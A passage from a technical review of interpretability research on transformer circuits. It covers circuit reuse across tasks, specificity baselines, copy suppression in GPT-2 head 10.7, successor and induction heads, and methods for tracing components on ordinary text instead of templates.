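The same six heads were important in four other tasks: sums that are two too high, multiple-choice questions with the answer letter shifted forward by one, a cipher that shifts each letter forward by two, and addition in base 8. Ablating them greatly reduced accuracy in all four tasks and usually restored the ordinary answer. But some accuracy remained in the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other components must also contribute to those.

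Base-8 addition shows that a model can reuse a component on a new task without mastering that task. The answer to 13+35 is 48 in base 10 and 50 in base 8. Gemma-2 9B seems to add in base 10 and then sometimes adjust the digits. It correctly left the answer unchanged in 93% of the sums that needed no adjustment, but adjusted correctly in only 16% of those where both digits had to change and 14% where only the last digit did. With the six heads ablated, it never adjusted anything, so these heads are needed for both its right and wrong adjustments. The heads therefore carry over a way of shifting an answer rather than a method for base-8 arithmetic.

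All five tasks consist of a familiar step followed by a shift. Ye and colleagues don't claim that the heads can apply any function, and they leave open whether other functions would use the same circuit or several specialised ones.

### Combining circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found circuits for simple operations on strings of symbols. Similar operations had overlapping circuits, and circuits could be combined to represent more complex functions of the model.

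Composition is a more demanding test than overlap because it involves predicting what a new circuit will do. But a combined circuit could succeed because it has more components, or because it contains two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found two separate mechanisms when they ran circuit discovery on a mixture of two tasks. Combining circuits of the same size for unrelated operations would provide a baseline. If one operation has to act on the result of another, patching the intermediate result would show whether the second part of the circuit uses it.

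### Does another task's circuit do as much damage?

Li and Subramani raise the main challenge to claims of reuse, which is that a component may appear in two circuits because nearly every task depends on it. They studied IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They used Qwen3 4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

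For every prompt, they kept the top 10% of components. They call circuits consistent if most of each prompt's circuit belongs to the task's common circuit, meaning the components kept for at least half the prompts. To test whether the common circuit is specific to its task, they zero-ablated it and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating other tasks' circuits:

specificity gap for task A = loss on A without A's circuit − average loss on A without each other task's circuit

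Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is then 2 points, so the addition circuit is hardly more important for addition than the other tasks' circuits. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons and with a second discovery method, relevance patching (RelP).

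| What the circuit contains | Method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the common circuit | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent but not specific, and the opposite is true of neuron circuits. The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced outputs with their averages instead of zeros. The shared neurons can still be important despite the low consistency of neuron circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, a common circuit had 2,242 neurons on average, less than 1% of the total, and removing neurons like these did much more damage to their own task than to others.

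IOI is an exception, because ablating its common neuron circuit left the models' accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also examined Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Removing the 256 features in the common IOI circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% of features for each individual prompt cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the features common to most prompts represent the template, while those that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A circuit can therefore be consistent across prompts because the prompts share a template.

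Consistency can also be high before a model can do the task. Li and Subramani examined OLMo-2-1B at several points in training. During the first 32 billion tokens, between 44% and 67% of each prompt's circuit, on average, consisted of components found in the circuits of at least 95% of the task's prompts. This share later fell. During the early period, accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was close to chance, so the recurring components can hardly have formed a mechanism for solving those tasks.

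### Why the circuits share so many MLP blocks

The specificity gap under EAP-IG is small because most of the circuits include nearly all of the model's MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of its components contains about 24. On addition prompts, an average of 23.7 of these were MLP blocks. The base Gemma model's common circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit included all 28 MLP blocks.

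Switching off nearly every MLP block would damage almost any task, whichever circuit the list of blocks came from. It may also reduce accuracy so far that the test cannot detect smaller differences between circuits. Part of the problem is that the components differ so much in size. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, but EAP-IG gives its whole output a single score, whichever neurons a task uses.

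Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random control that had the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks, drawn from the rest of the model. This accounts for the damage that removing that many components would do anyway. But when a circuit contains all or nearly all of the MLP blocks, too few remain outside it for a matching control. The control then has fewer MLP blocks or fewer components overall, which makes the circuit look more important than it is. The specificity gap doesn't use this control, so it is unaffected.

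In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks but only three heads. Two of the heads seem to have general roles. Head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention to the start of the text, which researchers usually interpret as doing nothing. Head 15.18 attends to the parts of the prompt that matter for the task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the names in IOI and 47% on the true and false values in Boolean logic.

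Li and Subramani criticise earlier studies, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, for not separating a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This is only partly fair to Merullo and colleagues, who did compare their circuits with those for other tasks. Shared MLP blocks also can't account for the 78% overlap, because the two circuits contained only attention heads. Their intervention also tested how the heads interact, which Li and Subramani's ablations don't do.

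Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits and ablated only the components unique to one circuit in each pair. Only addition had task-specific components. Ablating them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the unique components hurt the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

### Why the two discovery methods disagree

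The two methods often select different components for the same task. Their component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, and EAP-IG's circuits contained more MLP blocks, especially in the Gemma models.

Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies the change in a component's output by an estimate of its effect on the answer, but RelP's estimate treats each head's attention weights as fixed. It therefore counts a component's effect on what a later head copies, but not its effect on where that head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work mainly by changing where the name-movers attend, so we expect RelP to underestimate their importance. Li and Subramani don't test this explanation, and other differences between the methods may also matter.

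How general the circuits look depends on the discovery method. The average overlap between circuits for different tasks was 0.56 with EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP. RelP's specificity gap also varied sharply between models. It averaged 5.4 points, but was above 13 points in both Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three. A claim that two tasks share a circuit should therefore hold under more than one discovery method, particularly if the claim is about whole components.

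### Universal, family-shared and task-specific units

Zhang and colleagues ask whether tasks use a component in the same way, and not only whether it appears in both circuits. They extended Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), their gradient-based method, to compare twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. From each task's gradients, SCA takes the main directions within each unit (a head or one of an MLP block's two weight matrices), and then it sorts the units as follows:

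1. For every pair of tasks, measure how far the unit's directions coincide. The score is 1 if one task's directions contain the other's and 0 if the two sets are at right angles.
2. Compare the score with those of random sets of directions, then weight it by the unit's importance to both tasks.
3. Label the unit universal if the weighted scores are high across all the tasks, or family-shared if they stand out within one group of related tasks.
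4. Label it task-specific if it is much more important to one task than to any other and has little weighted overlap with the rest. Any unit left over is mixed.

In symbols, the score for unit u on tasks s and t is

overlap(u, s, t) = ‖(Uₛ)ᵀ Uₜ‖² / min(rₛ, rₜ)

where the columns of Uₛ and Uₜ are the unit's directions for the two tasks, rₛ and rₜ are the numbers of directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

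Zhang and colleagues checked the labels by restricting the residual stream to the directions belonging to a set of units and measuring the change in each task's logit difference, which they call lift. They compared this lift with the lift from random sets of the same size.

| Set of units | Size | Lift on its own tasks | Lift on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 9 | 0.86 to 4.51 on all twelve | none left |
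| Specific to greater-than | 2 | 0.32 and 0.40 | −0.50 to −0.02 |
| Specific to subject–verb agreement | 2 | 0.53 to 0.80 | −0.01 to 2.20 |
| Specific to IOI | 6 | 0.67 | −0.53 to −0.04 |

All nine universal units are attention heads in the first three layers, including head 0.1, a duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit. The units for particular tasks or families are mostly heads in layers 7 to 11. The text of the paper lists seven IOI-specific heads, although its table of results counts six. Six of the seven listed heads belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, where they are S-inhibition, name-mover or backup name-mover heads. On this evidence, the early stages of the IOI circuit are more widely shared than the later ones.

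The evidence for the family labels is weaker. The two agreement heads had a lift of 2.20 on a gender-bias task, more than on agreement, although logit differences aren't on the same scale across tasks. The main greater-than heads include head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues identified as a negative name-mover in IOI. This could explain why the greater-than set has a lift of −0.50 on IOI, larger in magnitude than its lift on either greater-than task. Zhang and colleagues mark the IOI effect as highly significant in their table, although they write that the set has no notable effect outside its family.

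IOI and colored objects didn't form a family in this analysis, although their circuits overlapped by 78% in GPT-2 medium. These results don't necessarily conflict, since Merullo and colleagues switched to GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small was poor at colored objects. The IOI-specific heads had a lift of −0.53 on colored objects, which fits the finding that the inhibition heads slightly hindered that task in GPT-2 medium.

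Li and Subramani found that the shared components were mainly MLP blocks, while SCA's universal units are all heads. The two methods measure different things. If two tasks use different neurons in the same MLP block, Li and Subramani's method counts the block as shared, but SCA may not, because the directions differ. That would also fit Li and Subramani's finding that neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap. The studies also used different models and tasks, so they don't show which account is right for any one model.

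The two papers also choose their task-specific sets differently. SCA selects units that stand out for a task or family, whereas Li and Subramani take whatever appears in only one of two circuits, which may include a lot of noise. This may be why SCA finds specific units more often.

### What a claim of reuse needs

A claim of reuse needs a baseline from unrelated tasks, calculated in the same way and at the same level of detail. An overlap of 0.78 would mean little in a model where any two tasks overlap by 0.75. Ideally, some baseline tasks should require the same kind of answer as the tasks being compared, and others a different kind. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), heads selected on symbolic prompts also influenced the answers to natural-language prompts, but both kinds of prompt called for a yes or a no. The heads could be shared because they weigh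 evidence or because they help to produce yes-or-no answers. Li and Subramani's three multiple-choice tasks had overlaps of 0.46 to 0.86 under RelP, possibly in part because they share a format.

The ablation also needs a control that ablates the same number of other heads and MLP blocks in similar layers. If a circuit contains too many MLP blocks for such a control to exist, researchers can use a smaller circuit or divide the blocks into neurons. Ye and colleagues' ablation has a further safeguard, since it removed the shift but left ordinary addition working. If addition had failed too, the six heads might have been necessary for any arithmetic.

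Finally, the shared components have to perform the same function in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues tested this by controlling where the inhibition heads attended and measuring how the mover heads responded. A stricter test would copy the inhibition heads' output from an IOI prompt into a colored-objects prompt. If that output encodes a position to avoid, such as the second item in the list, the mover heads should attend less to the second colour, even though the output came from a sentence about names. If it encodes a particular name instead, it should not affect the mover heads.

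## What do components found on templates do in ordinary text?

Nearly all the circuits described so far come from prompts that researchers wrote, generated from templates or took from question sets. Researchers have also measured what a few individual attention heads do in text from books, web pages and newspapers, which is a harder case. But as of October 2026, no published study appears to have kept a whole IOI or subject–verb agreement circuit found on templates unchanged and measured its faithfulness on sentences from a corpus.

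### Why patching is hard on ordinary text

Suppose a novel contains the words "After Sarah and her brother sold the farm, Sarah sent most of the money to". Almost every step of activation patching is difficult here, even though the text resembles an IOI prompt, with two people, one repeated name and a missing recipient.

The sentence doesn't come with a matching counterfactual. Replacing the second "Sarah" with "her brother" would swap the roles, as in an IOI counterfactual, but it would also add a token, so the two prompts would no longer align. A researcher could write a counterfactual of equal length by hand, but doing this for thousands of sentences would be impractical. The next sentence in the corpus will also have its names at different positions, so the researcher can't average scores by position or compute the per-template means that Wang and colleagues used for ablation.

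Scoring is also difficult, because a logit difference requires one right answer and one wrong one, and the next word might be "him", "her", "a" or "charity". Comparing all of the model's next-word probabilities before and after the patch avoids having to choose these two words, but it also counts changes unrelated to the recipient, such as a shift from "a" to "the".

Finally, sentences like this are rare, so a circuit could be necessary for processing them and still have almost no effect on the model's average performance over a corpus. A researcher who collects these sentences by searching for a fixed pattern ends up with something close to a template again.

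### Pooling prompts of different lengths

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) addresses the alignment problem. Ordinary EAP adds up an edge's scores over all token positions. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another may therefore get a total near zero, and an edge with small effects everywhere may outrank one with a single large effect. For IOI in GPT-2 small, preventing scores from cancelling changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while scoring different subsets of the data in the same way changed only 3.9%.

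Their method is position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which Feldhus and colleagues later applied to rating prompts. PEAP scores each edge separately at each position, and it also scores the connections between positions, which run through attention heads. To score one of these connections, it replaces one query, key or value with its corrupted version, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient.

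For prompts of unequal length, Haklay and colleagues add a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains in the same order:

1. Divide each prompt into spans of consecutive tokens. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" fills the subject span. In another prompt, "Black Plague" fills the same span with more tokens.
2. Score the edges between individual tokens, as before.
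3. For each edge between two spans, add the scores of all the token-level edges it covers, and average the totals over prompts.
4. Build the circuit from the highest-scoring span-level edges.
5. To test the circuit on a prompt, expand each span-level edge back into its token-level edges.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and applied schemas well enough for the experiments, and its schemas improved when the input also marked the tokens to which the studied model was sensitive. In the greater-than task, for example, the answer has to exceed the last two digits of the start year. Claude's schema put all four digits into one span without the marks, but separated the last two when it had them, as the human-written schema did.

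The position-aware circuits predicted the same next token as the full model about as often as ordinary circuits with many more edges. On greater-than, they had several orders of magnitude fewer edges. However, the test prompts still came from templates for IOI, greater-than and a set of 33 sentence frames about gender bias. The schemas also require spans to appear in a fixed order, which seriously limits their use on ordinary text. For example, a schema that labels the giver and the recipient can't pool an active sentence with its passive version, because the two roles appear in the opposite order.

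Specifying a circuit's positions more precisely may also make it more fragile. The S2 hacking that Nainani and colleagues found on DoubleIO prompts depends on the circuit keeping heads only at particular positions.

### The head that lowers the right answer

Most of these difficulties disappear when researchers study the direct effect of a single head. They can replace what the head adds to the final logits with its average contribution over a corpus. This requires no partner prompt or alignment between sentences, and every token in the corpus is a test case.

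McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small in this way. Wang and colleagues had classed it as a negative name-mover because, on IOI prompts, it attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit of "Mary". It seems odd for training to produce a head that works against the right answer. McDougall and colleagues propose that the head has a more general function, which they call copy suppression:

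1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In ordinary text, repeating an earlier word is often a mistake. One passage in the corpus reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the next word is "passwords". The head lowers the logit of a third "Adobe", which improves the prediction. The correct answer to every IOI prompt is a name already in the prompt, so there the same operation lowers the correct answer's logit. The original description was therefore accurate for the template but misleading about the head, and testing more IOI prompts would not have corrected it.

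Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that Wang and colleagues saw when they knocked out the name-mover heads. With those heads gone, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the later heads' compensation to these two heads. The backup name-movers use a different mechanism, which is only partly understood.

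The first evidence for copy suppression in ordinary text comes from OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where removing the head did the most harm. In 80% of the sample, the head attended to a word the model was about to repeat and lowered that word's logit.

They then examined the head's weights, which let them test every token in the vocabulary without choosing any sentences. If the head attended to only one token, that token would be among the ten most suppressed for 84.7% of the vocabulary. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". If the vector at the current position contained only the prediction of one token, the head would attend to that token more than to any other for 95.7% of the vocabulary. On OpenWebText, where activations are less clean than these idealized inputs, the token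 that the head attended to was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of the cases where attention was strong.

### How much of the head's effect does copy suppression explain?

To put a number on the explanation, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. Their ablation restricts the head's output in two ways:

- From each earlier token's contribution, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of that same token.
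- It keeps these contributions only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, just before the head acts, predicts most strongly as the next word. It replaces the other contributions with averages.

They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

share recovered = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head removed)

D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's next-word probabilities. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If removing the head gave a divergence of 0.10 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.02, the share recovered would be 80%. The actual share is 76.9%, but other versions of the test give quite different results.

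| Test | Share of the head's direct effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Restrict only what the head writes | 81.1% |
| Restrict only which tokens it reads from | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Both, on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Both, scored by net change in loss | 82% |
| Both, scored by absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted word alone | 25% |
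| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | 61% |

Loss is the penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability. The net score lets errors cancel. If the ablated head makes the loss 0.02 too high on one word and 0.02 too low on another, the net error is zero, but the average absolute error is 0.02. The drop from a net score of 82% to an absolute score of 45% means that copy suppression predicts the head's average benefit well but its effect on individual words much less well. Many of the poorly explained effects are small, and the absolute score rises to 73.3% among the predictions with the largest changes in loss.

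The ablation also fits other heads surprisingly well, recovering more than half of the direct effect of many heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 has the highest score, but 76.9% is less impressive when a head with some other function can easily reach 50%. The weight analysis is more specific to head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues compared it with duplicate-token heads and name-movers, whose weights did not match predicted words to earlier occurrences in the same way.

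The last two rows of the table show a stricter test of the mechanism's second step, which checks whether the predicted word alone determines where the head attends and leaves the head's output unrestricted. It mostly does not, with 25% recovered. The share rises to 61% when the test also counts related forms, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fits an adjustment for every token in the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues conclude that the head has other important functions, although they suspect that many of the remaining failures are copy suppression that the test misses.

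Even on the less favourable figures, head 10.7 does much the same thing in web text as in IOI prompts, and describing it properly required the corpus. The result also casts doubt on narrower labels. Zhang and colleagues' gradient method placed the head among those specific to the greater-than task, yet it is active on all kinds of text. It is less clear how far the finding extends to other models. In GPT-2 medium, the weight test identified two heads that were also among the three most negative on IOI, and in Pythia models the pattern was weaker.

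### Heads with several functions

A head that looks simple on artificial input may do several unrelated things in a corpus. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "14" into "15". Their test set contains only isolated numbers, days, months and letters, so it is even further from ordinary language than a template. A head passes if its weights favour the correct next item over the rest of the series for more than half of the tokens. Such heads exist in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

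Gould and colleagues then tested head 12.0, the clearest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, on 128 random passages from The Pile, a large and varied text corpus. They selected the predictions that the head improved and sorted them by which words it attended to and which word came next. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total improvement. The head also helped to copy earlier words and to predict numbers larger than one already mentioned. More surprisingly, it helped to write acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". Another 28.7% of the improvement fitted none of these categories.

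The 38.2% can't be compared with the 76.9% for copy suppression, which was measured by removing everything else the head does. Gould and colleagues instead counted a prediction as succession if the next word followed, in its series, one of the five tokens that received the most attention. Their figure also leaves out predictions that the head made worse, and McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 does harm almost as often as it helps. Still, nobody would have expected acronyms from lists of days and months, so the account from the artificial test was correct but seriously incomplete.

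Induction heads have the longest history of this kind. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define them by how they copy repeated sequences of random tokens. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that meet this definition and also do more flexible things on meaningful text:

- One head helps to repeat "Dursley", "Potters" and "a small son" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book.
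- Another, on a sentence given in English, French and German, attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the one coming next.
- A third works on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the kinds of word before it. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right kind.

These are selected examples, and the third uses generated lines. For broader evidence, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts later words in a passage, using the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th. In small models with attention heads but no MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of this improvement. The improvement also shrank in small models with MLP blocks, although the evidence that induction heads are its main source is weaker there. They ran no ablations on large models, so they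 had only correlations for those.

More recent work on synthetic sequences doesn't always test natural language as extensively. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic token sequences when their induction heads were removed, while removing random heads had little effect. Its follow-up on natural language tested one of these models on a simple sentence construction. This is a useful check, but sentences built for a test have much the same limits as templates.

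### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Ordinary text can also mislead if it all comes from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier Google model that turns a whole sentence into a vector. They treated each of the vector's 768 entries as a neuron and read the ten sentences that activated it most.

The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from a collection of novels, people took documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Each dataset suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

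Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. A convincing pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular.

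Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so a simple classifier can usually identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and to resemble one another, whatever the direction represents.

Some directions do keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. For about 6% of neuron-word pairs, the trend went the same way in the novels and the Wikipedia passages, compared with about 3% expected by chance given how often such trends occurred in each dataset.

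How much this weakens the findings about heads depends on the method. Bolukbasi and colleagues made no interventions and studied sentence vectors in a different kind of model. McDougall and colleagues also looked at top examples, but they then analysed the weights and ablated the head over a sample of the whole corpus. That makes their explanation much harder to dismiss as an illusion, although they scored it only on web text. Repeating the calculation separately on computer code, fiction and legal documents would show whether their score of 76.9% is typical. The labels that Franco and colleagues gave to signals in ACC++ are more vulnerable to this problem because they rest on the passages where each signal is strongest.

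### Tracing any prediction without a partner prompt

Another approach starts with an arbitrary sentence and asks which parts of the model contributed to its prediction. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, do this without patching. At each point in the network, the vector y is a sum of terms z₁, z₂ and so on, one for each contribution. They measure how close each term is to the total:

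importance(zⱼ) = p(zⱼ) / Σₖ p(zₖ), where p(z) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If y = (4, 0) is the sum of (3, 0) and (1, 0), the two terms have p equal to 3 and 1, so their importances are 0.75 and 0.25. A term that points the opposite way gets zero. The method starts from the final vector at the last token, keeps the contributions above a threshold, moves down to where they came from, and repeats. It needs only one run of the model. For 50 IOI prompts, the whole procedure took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

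On IOI in GPT-2 small, the routes consist largely of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, along with several heads that appear on almost every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then subtract the results for prompts with three different names, and these extra heads disappear. The previous-token heads also disappear, because although they are in the original circuit, they are equally important with or without a repeated name.

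For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues used contrast prompts with a start year ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the greater-than heads were about as important on those prompts as on the originals, perhaps because the model still has to avoid the ending 00. The same heads were less important when the start year ended in 00. A contrast prompt that needs part of the same computation can therefore hide that part of the circuit.

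Because the method needs no templates, Ferrando and Voita could apply it to Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a corpus of web text. For function words such as prepositions, they could often infer the part of speech by looking at which components were important. The patterns were more mixed for nouns and verbs. Previous-token heads were almost always the most important heads in their layers. When the tokenizer had split a word, other heads gathered information from its earlier pieces. The first full stop in a text was processed differently, even when it marked an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". Its vector stayed almost unchanged between the first few layers and the last few, and it functioned for later tokens like the marker at the start of a text.

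A specialised head can look unimportant when its effect is averaged over a corpus. The heads most important for addition were among the least important on C4, and other heads stood out only on code or on languages other than English. Similarly, an S-inhibition head with a low average score on web text could still be essential in the few sentences where the model has to choose between two names.

Ferrando and Voita say that their method applies to any prediction. It can be run on any sentence, but the routes it finds for one sentence don't necessarily describe another. The method also measures how much a component contributes to a vector, not what would happen to the prediction without it. Because it takes each head's attention weights as given, it can't explain why a name-mover attends to one name and not the other. *The Same But Different*, which compared IOI circuits across languages, used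 both information flow routes and path patching, and notes that the routes tend to include more generic components and give larger circuits.

### From single heads to a whole circuit

Knowing what a head does in a corpus doesn't establish that its circuit operates there. McDougall and colleagues explain how head 10.7 responds when earlier components predict a repeated word. They don't test whether the connections that define the IOI circuit hold in ordinary text, with duplicate-token heads passing information to the S-inhibition heads and these in turn directing the name-movers. Hanna and colleagues study agreement circuits on sentences that vary in structure, which is somewhat closer to natural text, but they found and tested each circuit on the same dataset.

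A direct test looks feasible for IOI, at least on a narrow class of passages. A researcher could search a large corpus for places where two single-token names appear, one is repeated, and the next word is the other. Replacing the repeated name with the other one would give each passage a partner of equal length, and the logit difference between the two names would serve as the score. The passages would not need to align with one another, because a frozen EAP-IG circuit uses the same edges at every position and each passage needs to match only its own partner. The researcher could then compare the frozen circuit with a circuit of the same size found on other corpus passages.

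Pronouns would complicate the swap. If "Sarah" becomes "David" and the sentence goes on to mention "her money", the partner prompt contains a contradiction that the original lacks, and patching would also pick up the model's response to that contradiction. Ordinary passages also contain clues that the templates exclude, such as which person the paragraph is about. If the frozen circuit scored badly, the IOI heads might still be working as they do on templates while other heads used those clues. Checking whether the S-inhibition heads still steer the name-movers away from the repeated name would help distinguish this case from a real change of mechanism.
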